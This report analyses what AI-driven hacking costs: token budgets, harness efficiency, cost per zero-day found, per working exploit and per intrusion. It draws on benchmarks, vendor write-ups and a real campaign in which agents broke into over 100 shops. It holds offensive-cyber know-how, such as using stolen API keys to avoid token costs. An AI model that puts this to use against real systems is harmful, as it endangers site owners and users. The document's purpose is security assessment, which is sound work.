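When the range of tokens needed to succeed is narrow, ten short attempts nearly always fail because none gets far enough. When the range is wide, some attempts succeed early by luck, so ten attempts do better than one. Jorgensen and colleagues found narrow ranges and conclude that a longer attempt and more attempts are not interchangeable.

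McFadyen and colleagues compared using a token budget on one attempt with splitting it among several, but only outside cybersecurity. They counted a split budget as successful if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the largest budget among ten attempts raised the average success rate on all five benchmarks. The gain was 28 percentage points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, but only 6 on TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line, and 3 on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of programming tasks. Splitting helped only when the total budget was at least 5 million tokens on TerminalBench and 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten attempts than with one. Hacking tasks are more like TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro than like medical questions, because the agent has to build up its understanding of a system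 step by step.

Progress in long attempts also slows eventually. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems on four benchmarks at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings, as in chess. Making independent attempts and keeping the best raises the rating by exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten attempts beats a single one 10 times out of 11, and odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 Elo points. All the agents kept improving with more tokens, but their rate of improvement peaked and then declined as the budget grew.

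Combining repeated refinement with parallel attempts may therefore work better than either alone. On competitive programming problems, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that repeatedly refining one answer used tokens more efficiently than generating several answers in parallel, at every budget tested. Parallel generation finished sooner, and running several lines of refinement at once gave the best results. An attacker could similarly use more tokens to finish sooner, but no comparable test on hacking tasks has been published.

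### The same model in different harnesses

The token budget also buys different amounts of progress in different harnesses. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, gave four agents ten CyberGym tasks. The agents received the code and a place to start looking, but no description of the flaw. Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Harness | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per task solved |
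|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 of 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | 5 of 10 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench's agent | 5 of 10 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

The most expensive harness cost more than 11 times as much per success as the cheapest. Lu and colleagues suggest this is partly because EnIGMA and Cybench's agent cut off old history, so the model may have had to repeat work and may have benefited less from caching. They didn't isolate this cause, and they ran each task only once, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a separate comparison in which costs differed by a factor of 33 between agent configurations on identical tasks.

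Lu and colleagues then sorted the tokens by activity across 200 runs, including runs with four methods meant to save money. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of the tokens, and working out how to trigger a flaw took 17.3%. Trigger conditions were the obstacle in 40% of failed runs, and understanding the code in 28%. In 38 runs there was no sign that the agent had tested a candidate input, and all 38 failed. The four methods preserved success at a lower total cost in only 39 of 160 comparisons with an unmodified agent, and all four made OpenCode more expensive.

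### Where more tokens add little

On HealthBench, a budget of 10 million tokens improved scores by only 0.3 points compared with the usual 16,000, according to McFadyen and colleagues. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens also added 0.3 percentage points. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

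Agents in AISI's cyber tests could check with certainty whether they had found the right flag. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of such feedback on difficult academic questions. A larger budget added 15.5 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it didn't. Attackers on live systems often have to judge success without this feedback, so their success rate may level off at a smaller budget than in the laboratory.

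Sometimes the model's ability, rather than the token budget, limits success. In AISI's range study, the newest models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps in the industrial attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found a plateau at some number of tokens in every period of model releases it examined, though the largest useful budget grew over time. Apparent plateaus can also be misleading. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr recalls a slight levelling off between 12 and 20 samples on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, that disappeared with more data.

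Kassianik and colleagues argue that defenders gain less than attackers from extra spending. Their defensive test, BOTS v1, asks an agent to investigate two simulated security incidents by searching a company's logs. For both kinds of task they compared each model's full results with its results at a limit of $0.80 per run:

| Model | Gain on attack tasks | Gain on defence tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 points | 2.6 points |
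| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 points | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 points | 6.9 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.0 points | 4.0 points |

Only the first two models fit the argument. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack, though its attack score had little room to rise. DeepSeek v4 Pro's attack runs were capped at $0.75, so they couldn't show any gain above $0.80.

Kassianik and colleagues also doubled the limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash on the defence tasks from $2.10 to $4.20, and its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%. The higher limit had little effect on actual spending, since the average run cost 47 cents under the lower limit and 42 cents under the higher one. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 8 of the 93 runs at the lower spending limit and 14 at the higher one. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, and extra spending can't improve an answer a model has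 already learned. GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points with no tools and no access to the logs.

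## Cost per vulnerability found

In the attack tests described so far, someone had planted a flaw in the target or knew that it contained one. In a search for zero-days, nobody knows in advance whether there is a flaw, so when a run finds nothing, the agent may have missed one or there may have been none. There is also no flag to retrieve, so someone has to check whether each reported flaw is real.

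The cost per vulnerability found is the cost of the whole search divided by the number of different, real flaws it turns up. Suppose a search takes n runs at an average cost of c and produces r reports, each of which costs h to check. If d different real flaws remain after checking, then

cost per vulnerability = (n × c + r × h) / d

Published prices often cover only part of the cost of finding a vulnerability. Some include only the run that found the flaw, and many leave out the cost of checking the findings. The number of runs also depends on how much the operator tells the agent about where to look, so an operator who already knows where the flaw is can make the search look very cheap.

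### The lucky run and the whole search

In Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using the model to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total. One run, which cost less than $50, found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. Carlini and colleagues add that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can know beforehand which run will succeed.

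If both figures are close to their limits, the search cost about 400 times as much as the successful run. Charging the whole $20,000 to the one flaw would also be wrong, because the money paid for several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means at least 36, the average was at most about $540 per finding. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these findings a person had confirmed.

In the thousand runs, Carlini and colleagues gave each agent a short instruction to find a vulnerability and pointed it at a different file. The model had first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw, and the agents started with the most promising. Another copy of the model then reviewed the reports and filtered out trivial ones. Because the runs covered different files, most of the money went on files where there was no serious flaw or the agent missed it. Someone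 who already knew the right file might find the flaw for $50 or might need several attempts, since one success doesn't show how reliably the model finds it.

The $50 run may also have been more expensive than most, since the average was under $20. Irregular's successful runs cost less than its failures, but in a bug hunt successful runs can cost more. An agent that finds nothing can report that and stop, while one that finds a flaw goes on to build a proof of concept.

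### What the operator tells the model

In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan ran a smaller search that shows how much the starting information matters. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes his test of OpenAI's o3 on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found one flaw in ksmbd by hand and wanted to see whether the model could find it too.

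Heelan used no agent or tools. Each run was a single prompt containing source code and a description of the software, and a single answer. He told o3 to look for one class of memory error, called use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory that it has already released. He also urged it to report nothing rather than report a flaw that wasn't there. He ran the test 100 times with only the code around the known flaw, and 100 times with a larger body of code:

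| | Smaller extract | Larger extract |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,300 | 12,000 |
| Input tokens per run | 27,000 | 100,000 |
| Runs that found the known flaw | 8 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Input tokens per success | about 340,000 | 10 million |

The smaller extract needed about 30 times fewer input tokens per success. With only one success in the larger set, the true ratio could be quite different, but one would expect the smaller extract to need fewer. Heelan also chose the smaller extract with some hindsight, including functions up to three calls away from the starting point because that was far enough to cover everything relevant to the known flaw. A person looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know how many calls to include.

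One of the reports in the larger set described a similar but new flaw in a different part of the code, which Heelan had not been looking for. IBM, which sells security services, puts the cost of the hundred runs at about $116. It also says a single run cost "a few dollars", but the total implies $1.16. The total probably refers to the larger set, because that set's prompts alone came to 10 million tokens.

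Finding the new flaw cost $1.16 if only the successful run is counted and $116 if all 100 runs are. The $116 is a rough guide to what the next search would cost, because one success in 100 runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.025% to 5.4% (the exact 95% interval). That range puts the expected API cost of finding this flaw again between about $21 and $4,600.

The $116 also leaves out Heelan's own time. He estimated that there were about 50 false reports for every real one. If he needed half an hour to reject each false report, that would be 25 hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, that time would cost $2,500, more than 20 times as much as the model.

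### Checking the findings

How long it takes to check a reported flaw depends on its type. In languages such as C, a programming mistake can make a program read or write memory it should not touch. The tool AddressSanitizer detects this when it happens, so an agent that triggers the tool has shown that the flaw is real. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and all proved genuine. Carlini and colleagues also report no false positives in their search of FFmpeg, a widely used audio and video program.

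There is no such tool for logic flaws, such as a login page that someone can get past without a password. The program does what its code tells it to do, but not what its owner intended. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check does not work for these flaws.

A crash doesn't show how serious a flaw is, either. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they checked. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, gives results for 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The two samples may contain different mixes of flaws, but the second is much larger and shows less agreement with the model's ratings. Reviewers in that sample checked about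 1.6 reports for each serious flaw they confirmed, so a cost per serious flaw based on the model's own ratings would be too low by that factor, before adding the reviewers' pay.

Defenders also have to get the flaw fixed, an expense attackers can skip. By that date, Anthropic had told software maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and they had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic now considers checking, reporting and fixing flaws to be the bottleneck, rather than finding them.

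### The $20 WordPress flaw

Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* reports that researchers from two security companies, TrendAI and CHT Security, took three days to build an automated system that searches for vulnerabilities in WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for the software behind many websites. In 72 hours of scanning, the system found more than 300 zero-days that the researchers classed as critical. It installed the plugins on test machines and tried out the suspected flaws, which removed over 80% of the false positives. Steven Yu of TrendAI put the average cost at about $20 per vulnerability.

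His team then spent 30 to 60 minutes checking each finding by hand. For 300 findings, that is 150 to 300 hours, or roughly four to seven and a half weeks of work for one person. The next table shows the cost at three assumed hourly rates.

| Cost of the checker's time | Checking per finding | With $20 for the search |
|---|---|---|
| $50 an hour | $25 to $50 | $45 to $70 |
| $100 an hour | $50 to $100 | $70 to $120 |
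| $200 an hour | $100 to $200 | $120 to $220 |

Even at the faster pace, checking costs more than the search once the checker's time costs over $40 an hour. The table also leaves out time spent on false reports that passed the automatic test. Yu called human review the main bottleneck. An attacker might check less carefully, since a false report would lead to a failed exploit rather than damage their reputation with a software maintainer.

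The $20 cost per finding is hard to reconcile with the article's other figures. The researchers' dashboard recorded about 222 million tokens across 95 tasks. At $20 each, 300 findings cost $6,000, or about $27 per million tokens. That is more than Anthropic's $25 price for Opus 4.6 output and over 30 times the $0.85 average that AISI paid on its cyber range.

The article doesn't name the model, and some models cost more. Willison (2025), a software developer who tracks AI prices, listed Claude Opus 4 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At those prices, the average would reach $27 per million tokens only if a fifth of all tokens were output and cached input got no discount, and output is normally a much smaller share of the tokens an agent uses.

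The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different things. For example, the dashboard may have left out cached tokens, or the $20 may include other expenses. If Yu meant $20 per task, the total would be $1,900, or about $8.60 per million tokens, which is still ten times AISI's average. If the 222 million tokens covered everything and had the same mix and prices as AISI's, they would cost about $190 in all, or 63 cents per finding. In each case, human checking would be the larger expense at ordinary professional rates.

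### Two searches of FFmpeg

The security company depthfirst reports a similarly low price for FFmpeg, a much more carefully tested target. According to *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, the company's agent found 21 new flaws for roughly $1,000, or about $48 each, and confirmed each one by producing an input that triggered it. Google and Anthropic had already searched the same code, and depthfirst says it spent a tenth of what Anthropic did.

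Anthropic spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs, but it doesn't say how many flaws it found, so its cost per flaw is unknown. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus 4.6. depthfirst had no access to Mythos Preview, and it doesn't name the models it used or say what the $1,000 includes. For instance, it's unclear whether earlier test runs on the same code are counted. depthfirst sells the agent, so it has an interest in reporting a low figure.

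The flaws also vary in importance. depthfirst showed that a malicious video stream could exploit one of the 21 to take control of the program, while another makes FFmpeg request a huge amount of memory. The best-known FFmpeg flaw that Anthropic found was 16 years old, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

The cost per flaw also depends on how long the search lasts. For example, a program might have ten easy flaws, each of which a run has a 10% chance of finding, and ten hard ones with a 0.5% chance each. Each run costs $20, and checking is free.

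| Runs | Total cost | Different flaws found, on average | Average cost per flaw | Cost per additional flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | 7.0 | $29 | |
| 100 | $2,000 | 13.9 | $143 | about $260 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 19.9 | about $1,000 | about $3,000 |

The model and the program are the same in every row. The average cost per flaw rises because later runs mostly find the easy flaws again. A team that stops after ten runs can truthfully report $29 per flaw, while a team that continues until it has found nearly every flaw will report $1,000. Depthfirst's price is therefore more impressive if the earlier searches had removed the easy flaws, and less impressive if Google and Anthropic had mostly looked at other parts of FFmpeg's 1.5 million lines of code.

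### Why the prices are hard to compare

The reported cost of finding a flaw was $20 in a WordPress plugin and up to $540 in OpenBSD. These figures don't show which AI system was more efficient, because the targets were so different. There are more than a million WordPress plugins, and volunteers without a security budget maintain many of them, while OpenBSD's developers have spent decades looking for flaws. Yu warned that the $20 figure depends heavily on the quality of the code and might not hold elsewhere.

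False positives also distort the comparison. A loose filter lets more reports through, which lowers the cost per report but passes the cost of checking on to whoever reviews them. A strict filter raises the cost per report and leaves less to check, but it may also reject real flaws. None of these searches measured how many real flaws its filter rejected.

What counts as a success can change the cost even more. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, seven automated systems found and fixed flaws in open-source software. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gives a cost of about $152 per successful task, where a task could be proving a flaw, fixing it, assessing a report or grouping related submissions. Total spending was $359,000, and the systems found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones, so the cost per flaw was about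 $5,000, including the cost of writing fixes.

Published costs can also be too low because they leave out failed searches. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) describes how Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company, used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over sites running WordPress's core software. The search took ten hours and about $25, which Kues estimated from the share of his monthly subscription he had used, not from metered token prices. More importantly, companies publicise searches like this one because they succeeded. If 20 researchers each spent $25 on similar searches and only Kues found anything, finding the flaw cost $500.

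The $25 also leaves out Kues's work in choosing the target, directing the model and checking its output. Hacktron, another security company, reports that one of its own sessions took about $200 in tokens and one to two days of a professional researcher's time. At $100 an hour and eight hours a day, the researcher would cost four to eight times as much as the tokens. Hacktron argues that this labour saves money, because an unguided search of even a fairly small program can cost thousands of dollars.

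A fair comparison of two models needs the same code, instructions and check. Carlini and colleagues come close to this. They ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded each run's worst crash from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, while Mythos Preview produced 595.

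Anthropic doesn't give the cost of these runs. If both models used the same number and mix of tokens, Mythos Preview's higher list prices would make each low-tier crash a little over twice as expensive as with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6's most severe result was a single crash at tier 3, so it has no measured cost per complete takeover.

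## Cost per working exploit for a known vulnerability

Once a vulnerability is public, an attacker doesn't have to search for it. The announcement usually names the affected versions, and the fix shows which code was wrong. The attacker still has to write an exploit, and a program can often check it by running it against a vulnerable copy of the software. The cost per working exploit is the expected cost per success at this task, where a success is an exploit that passes the check. Attackers can reuse an exploit on other systems with the same flaw, so they don't pay this cost again for every victim.

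Published figures imply costs from about $4 to more than $1,500 per exploit. Much of that range comes from differences in the targets and in what the testers accepted as a working exploit.

### The first estimate

Most public vulnerabilities have an entry in the CVE list, a catalogue that gives each one a number and a short description. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 one-day vulnerabilities (another name for n-days), giving it their CVE descriptions. The agent had five tries at each and exploited 13 of the 15, and 40% of all its runs succeeded. An average run used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens, which cost $3.52 at the time. Dividing that by the 40% success rate gives $8.80 per working exploit.

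For comparison, Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25 per vulnerability, assuming 30 minutes of work at $50 an hour. They did not time an expert on the 15 vulnerabilities. The hourly rate comes from the same group's *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), which derived it from a salary of $100,000 a year.

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of the cost per exploit when the agent must find the vulnerability itself. Without the descriptions, the agent exploited only one of the 15 vulnerabilities. It took about as many actions per run as it did with them, so 75 runs would again have cost around $264, for between one and five successes. The cost per exploit would therefore be $53 to $264, or 6 to 30 times the cost with a description.

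These results are now out of date. The same tokens would cost $1.78 at Opus 4.6's list prices, even without caching. Models have also improved. In 2024, GPT-4 was the only one of ten models that exploited anything. A year later, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presented CVE-Genie, a system built on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Its agents install the vulnerable software, write an exploit and write a program that checks it. They succeeded on 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51%), at an average of $2.77 per vulnerability.

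A success cost about $2 and a failure up to $4, so $2.77 is probably the average across both. If that average includes everything spent on each vulnerability, each working exploit cost $5.44. But Ullah and colleagues ran the system three times, retrying the vulnerabilities it had failed to exploit. If $2.77 is the average for a single run, each working exploit cost at least $10.80.

### Quantro's $2.83

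In July 2026, Quantro Security (2026), which sells software for managing security risks, reported a larger measurement. Its agents tried to exploit 3,029 disclosed vulnerabilities and produced a verified exploit for 2,183 of them (72%). Quantro gives a median cost of $2.83 and a median time of 11 minutes.

Quantro describes the $2.83 median as the cost of a verified exploit in one place and as the cost per vulnerability in another. The first description suggests that the median covers only successes, which would leave out the 846 failures. A median also doesn't show how much the most expensive cases cost. If the costs follow a lognormal distribution, and about two thirds of successes cost between a third of the median and three times the median, the average success costs $5.17. The next table shows how much these two omissions could matter, using assumed costs for the failures.

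| Average cost of a failure | Cost per exploit if successes average $2.83 | Cost per exploit if successes average $5.17 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.83 | $3.93 | $6.27 |
| $10 | $6.71 | $9.05 |
| $50 | $22 | $25 |

The true cost per exploit is probably higher than $2.83, but it would stay below $30 even if each failure cost $50. These figures cover only computing, not building the system or paying anyone to run it.

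The sample is a bigger reason for caution. *The $3 Exploit* (Callahan, 2026), a news article about the study, reports that Quantro's vulnerabilities came largely from open-source software that runs in a container, an isolated environment that a program can build automatically. Such a sample will include little commercial software, which has secret source code and is often hard to install automatically.

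The mix of software tested can change the success rate a great deal. Ullah and colleagues also tested only open-source software, and CVE-Genie succeeded on 73% of vulnerabilities in libraries and frameworks (code that other programs use), 45% in web applications and 18% in desktop applications. On a sample of mostly libraries, CVE-Genie would have had about the same success rate as Quantro's newer system.

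Quantro also says that AI most easily exploits the flaws that defenders have learned to ignore. Of the vulnerabilities that AI exploited, 73% scored below 0.25 on EPSS, a system that predicts how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. And 89% were missing from the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. These percentages don't support the claim without the corresponding percentages for the 846 failures, because most vulnerabilities have low EPSS scores and are missing from the list.

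### What "verified" means

According to Callahan, Quantro's system checks an exploit by running it on a vulnerable copy of the software and looking for a sign of success that the system specified in advance. It then repeats the test on a fixed version and with harmless input, and the sign must not appear in either case. These controls rule out an exploit that appears to work against anything. Loginsoft, another security company, checked 998 of the results, but it also supplied data for the study and is Quantro's partner.

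A weaker check makes exploits look cheaper. CVE-Genie writes its own checking programs, and an early version of one accepted any output that contained the name of the expected error. A second agent rejected that version, and the system wrote a stricter one. When Ullah and colleagues removed such reviewing agents in a test on 15 vulnerabilities, false successes rose by 47%. *Data-Centric Benchmarking of Exploit Generation in LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade exploits against a rubric, so a good grade doesn't show that an exploit runs.

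Checks can also count successful attacks as failures. CVE-Bench tests agents on 40 vulnerable web applications, and the best published success rate is about 13%. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, found that the checking program sometimes crashed and the benchmark recorded the crash as a failed attack. This makes success rates look too low and exploits too expensive. Bulanek's company sells security testing and was evaluating an agent on the benchmark, so it had an interest in finding the fault.

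### Choosing among targets

The web test by Wiz Research and Irregular falls between searching for a flaw and exploiting a known one. The agents knew that each site had a flaw but not what it was. The companies also listed the bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw, for eight of the ten cases:

| Organisation in the original case | Cost per success | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | under $1 | $3,000 |
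| Domain registrar | $1 to $10 | $5,000 |
| Logistics company | under $1 | $18,000 |
| Financial technology company | under $1 | $2,000 |
| Games company | $1 to $10 | $27,500 |
| Customer-management software company | not solved | $12,000 |
| Bank | under $1 | $4,800 |
| Router company | $1 to $10 | $20,000 |

The agents solved the seven cases in the table for at most $34 in total, and those flaws had earned $80,300 in bounties. Companies set bounties mainly by the damage a flaw could do, and the hunters had to find these flaws on live sites, perhaps after checking many sites that had none. The two totals therefore don't show that an attacker or bounty hunter could turn $34 into $80,300. Bounty size is also a poor guide to how hard a flaw is for an agent to exploit, since the $18,000 flaw cost less to exploit than the $5,000 one.

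When the agents had to choose among the ten sites themselves, each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, because they moved between sites without following up promising leads, while the human tester focused on them. A success still cost between $1 and $10. Choosing among thousands of sites, most of them without a flaw, could cost far more.

### Cheap models and hard targets

Forescout, which sells security products, tested eight models in 2026 on two exercises that each required an exploit for a small vulnerable program. Each model had up to five attempts at the first exercise and went on to the second only if it succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 solved both, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-5 solved only the first, and GPT-5.3-Codex refused both. The other three failed the first.

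DeepSeek v3.2 was the cheapest model, at less than $0.70 for about 12 million tokens across all of Forescout's tasks. It did not produce a working exploit, and in the first exercise it got only as far as crashing the program. Its cost per working exploit is therefore unknown, and five failures rule out only success rates above about 45%.

Exploits for hard targets cost far more. ExploitBench, a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, all 41 already have fixes, and the test leaves V8's standard protections on. The benchmark divides an attack into five tiers, from reaching the vulnerable code to running code of the attacker's choice. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and Lee and Brumley verified the results. Each model had three trials per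 flaw, with up to 300 turns per trial.

The next table starts from spending and results reported by The Decoder and adds the averages.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 122 | 123 |
| Total cost | $36,428 | $3,075 |
| Average cost per trial | $299 | $25 |
| Flaws taken to the top tier | 21 of 41 | 2 of 41 |
| Cost per flaw taken to the top tier | about $1,730 | about $1,540 |

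These costs are rough. ExploitBench ran the test both with and without automatic prompts to keep going, and the costs and success counts may come from different versions of the test. The cost per flaw also counts a flaw once even if the model exploited it in all three trials. If that happened for every exploited flaw, the cost per successful trial would be about $580 for Mythos Preview and $510 for GPT-5.5.

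The two models have similar costs per flaw, but the GPT-5.5 figure is based on only two flaws. GPT-5.5's low price per trial would also not help an attacker who needs to exploit one of the 19 or more flaws that Mythos Preview exploited and GPT-5.5 did not.

Costs based only on successful trials are much lower. In AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026), a personal blog post, a successful Mythos Preview run typically cost $220 (range $72 to $360), and the cheapest successful run, by GPT-5.5, cost $14. Mythos Preview's total cost per exploited flaw was about eight times the cost of its typical successful run.

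### From proof of concept to usable attack

Even a verified proof of concept may be far from a usable attack. One of CVE-Genie's exploits crashes a Python library for reading database queries by giving it a very deeply nested input. The exploit cost $0.67 without the advisory that described the flaw, while with only the one-sentence CVE description it took two runs and cost $4.50. An attacker would still have to find an application that passes text from outsiders to this library, and the result would only be a crash. CVE-Genie had a high success rate on libraries, but an attacker can exploit a library's flaw only through a program that exposes it.

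The victim's configuration can also make an exploit fail. In another CVE-Genie test, the flaw let anyone delete a stored dataset without permission. The checking program first created a dataset with a known identifier, then confirmed that the exploit could delete it. On a real system, the attacker would have to find a valid identifier. Live systems may also use different settings from the test system, or be reachable only from inside a company's network.

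Some exploits work only part of the time, especially those that depend on how a program arranges its memory. Modern systems randomise that arrangement to make such attacks harder. A single success in a test doesn't show whether an exploit works 95% of the time or 20%, so an attacker may need to spend more on testing and improving it.

Testers can also switch protections off to make a flaw easier to study, but an exploit written without them may fail on an ordinary machine. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, lets evaluators configure these protections. Running the same task with and without a protection would show how much it adds to the cost of an exploit.

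Even ExploitBench, which keeps V8's protections on, doesn't test a full attack on a Chrome user, because Chrome also isolates the process that runs V8 from the rest of the computer and an attacker would usually need a second flaw to get out. Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company AISLE, reports that brokers pay $3 million for Chrome and Safari exploits and up to $9 million for one that takes over a smartphone without any action by its owner. Those buyers want flaws that nobody has fixed and exploits that work reliably from start to finish, so the price of a proof of concept for a known flaw is a poor guide to what they are buying.

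### What a human would cost

The cost of a human-written exploit depends on how many hours an expert needs and how often the expert fails, as well as on the wage. Fang and colleagues' figure of 30 minutes is far below one measured result. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 43 people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux memory flaws, or about 9.8 hours each. At $50 an hour, that is $489 per flaw, compared with $25 for 30 minutes. Quantro says a skilled researcher needs days or weeks, and one 40-hour week would cost $2,000 at the same wage. Depending on which of these times is right, a human cost between about 3 and 230 times as much as GPT-4's $8.80.

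The measured time doesn't settle how people and agents compare, because memory flaws in Linux differ from the mostly web-based flaws that Fang and colleagues chose. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same vulnerabilities, information and check, and would count the failures of both and the human work behind the agent's results. Fang and colleagues judged each run by hand. If that took five minutes a run at $50 an hour, checking 75 runs would have cost about $312, more than the $264 for the tokens.

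People can also be cheaper than agents. Wiz and Irregular describe an agent that investigated how an intruder had broken into a real company's server. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. A human investigator, who had the advantage of having seen the agent's approach fail, then found the cause in about five minutes, which would cost roughly $4 at $50 an hour.

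## Cost per successful intrusion

An attacker with a working exploit still has to find organisations that run the vulnerable software, break in and make use of the access. The cost per successful intrusion covers all of this. It is the total cost of a campaign, including failed attempts, divided by the number of targets where the attacker reached a stated level of access. The level matters because "access" can mean anything from being able to change one website to controlling every account in a company, and these differ greatly in value and difficulty.

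The most detailed figure from a real campaign is a security company's October 2026 estimate of about $50 per website, which includes only the cost of tokens.

### What a full account includes

Tokens are the easiest item to price, although attackers may not pay for them. Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, reports that attackers collect access keys for AI providers from compromised systems on a large scale. An attacker who uses a stolen key pays nothing for tokens, because the provider bills the key's owner.

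The attacker also needs a harness, servers to run it on, accounts with AI providers and a list of targets. Someone has to write the instructions, fix faults and review the results. Turning access into money takes more work after the break-in, such as stealing and selling card numbers. *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, an article by the security vendor Recorded Future, argues that skilled people's time has limited intrusions for most of the field's history, because hours wasted on one target can't be spent on other work. Agents cut the hours needed per target but don't eliminate the setup and follow-up work.

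Some costs are fixed, meaning that the attacker pays the same for ten targets as for ten thousand. Building the harness is the main one. The marginal cost is what one more intrusion adds to the bill. Let F be the fixed costs, N the number of targets attacked, y the yield (the share of attacked targets that the attacker compromises), a the average cost of attacking one target, successfully or not, and m the cost of making use of each success. Then

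cost per intrusion = F / (N × y) + a / y + m

The last two terms together are the marginal cost. The middle term is the expected cost per success from the earlier sections, with targets in place of attempts, so at a yield of 10% it covers one success and, on average, nine failures.

An intrusion can also cost less when an earlier intruder has done part of the work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made on the same system. A real campaign may save money this way too, if some of its targets still have openings that earlier attackers left. In a laboratory, evaluators would underestimate the cost of an attack if they didn't reset the target between attempts.

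### The campaign that NorForge observed

Cairn is an open-source platform on which several AI agents work on a problem together and share their findings on a common board. Its author says it was not meant for hacking. From about 2 October 2026, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the cybersecurity company NorForge, found about two dozen copies of Cairn that people were using maliciously and had left open to anyone on the internet, so he could watch the agents at work. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report, describes the most prolific of the people running these copies, a Chinese speaker.

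On 25 September the operator began sending agents against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October the agents had attacked more than 1,200 websites and broken into more than 100. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per successful break-in.

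A Russian-language news article, *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний*, gives more of NorForge's figures. The group behind the campaign used 14 Cairn dashboards and started more than 1,100 projects. Tasks cost about $5 on average, including failed and abandoned ones, and about 10% of attacks succeeded. The next table shows that these figures are consistent. Its second and third rows divide the $5,000 and the 100 successes by the number of websites and by the number of projects.

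| Basis | Tokens per target | Yield | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorForge's rounded figures | $5.00 | 10% | $50 |
| 1,200 websites | $4.17 | 8.3% | $50 |
| 1,100 projects | $4.55 | 9.1% | $50 |

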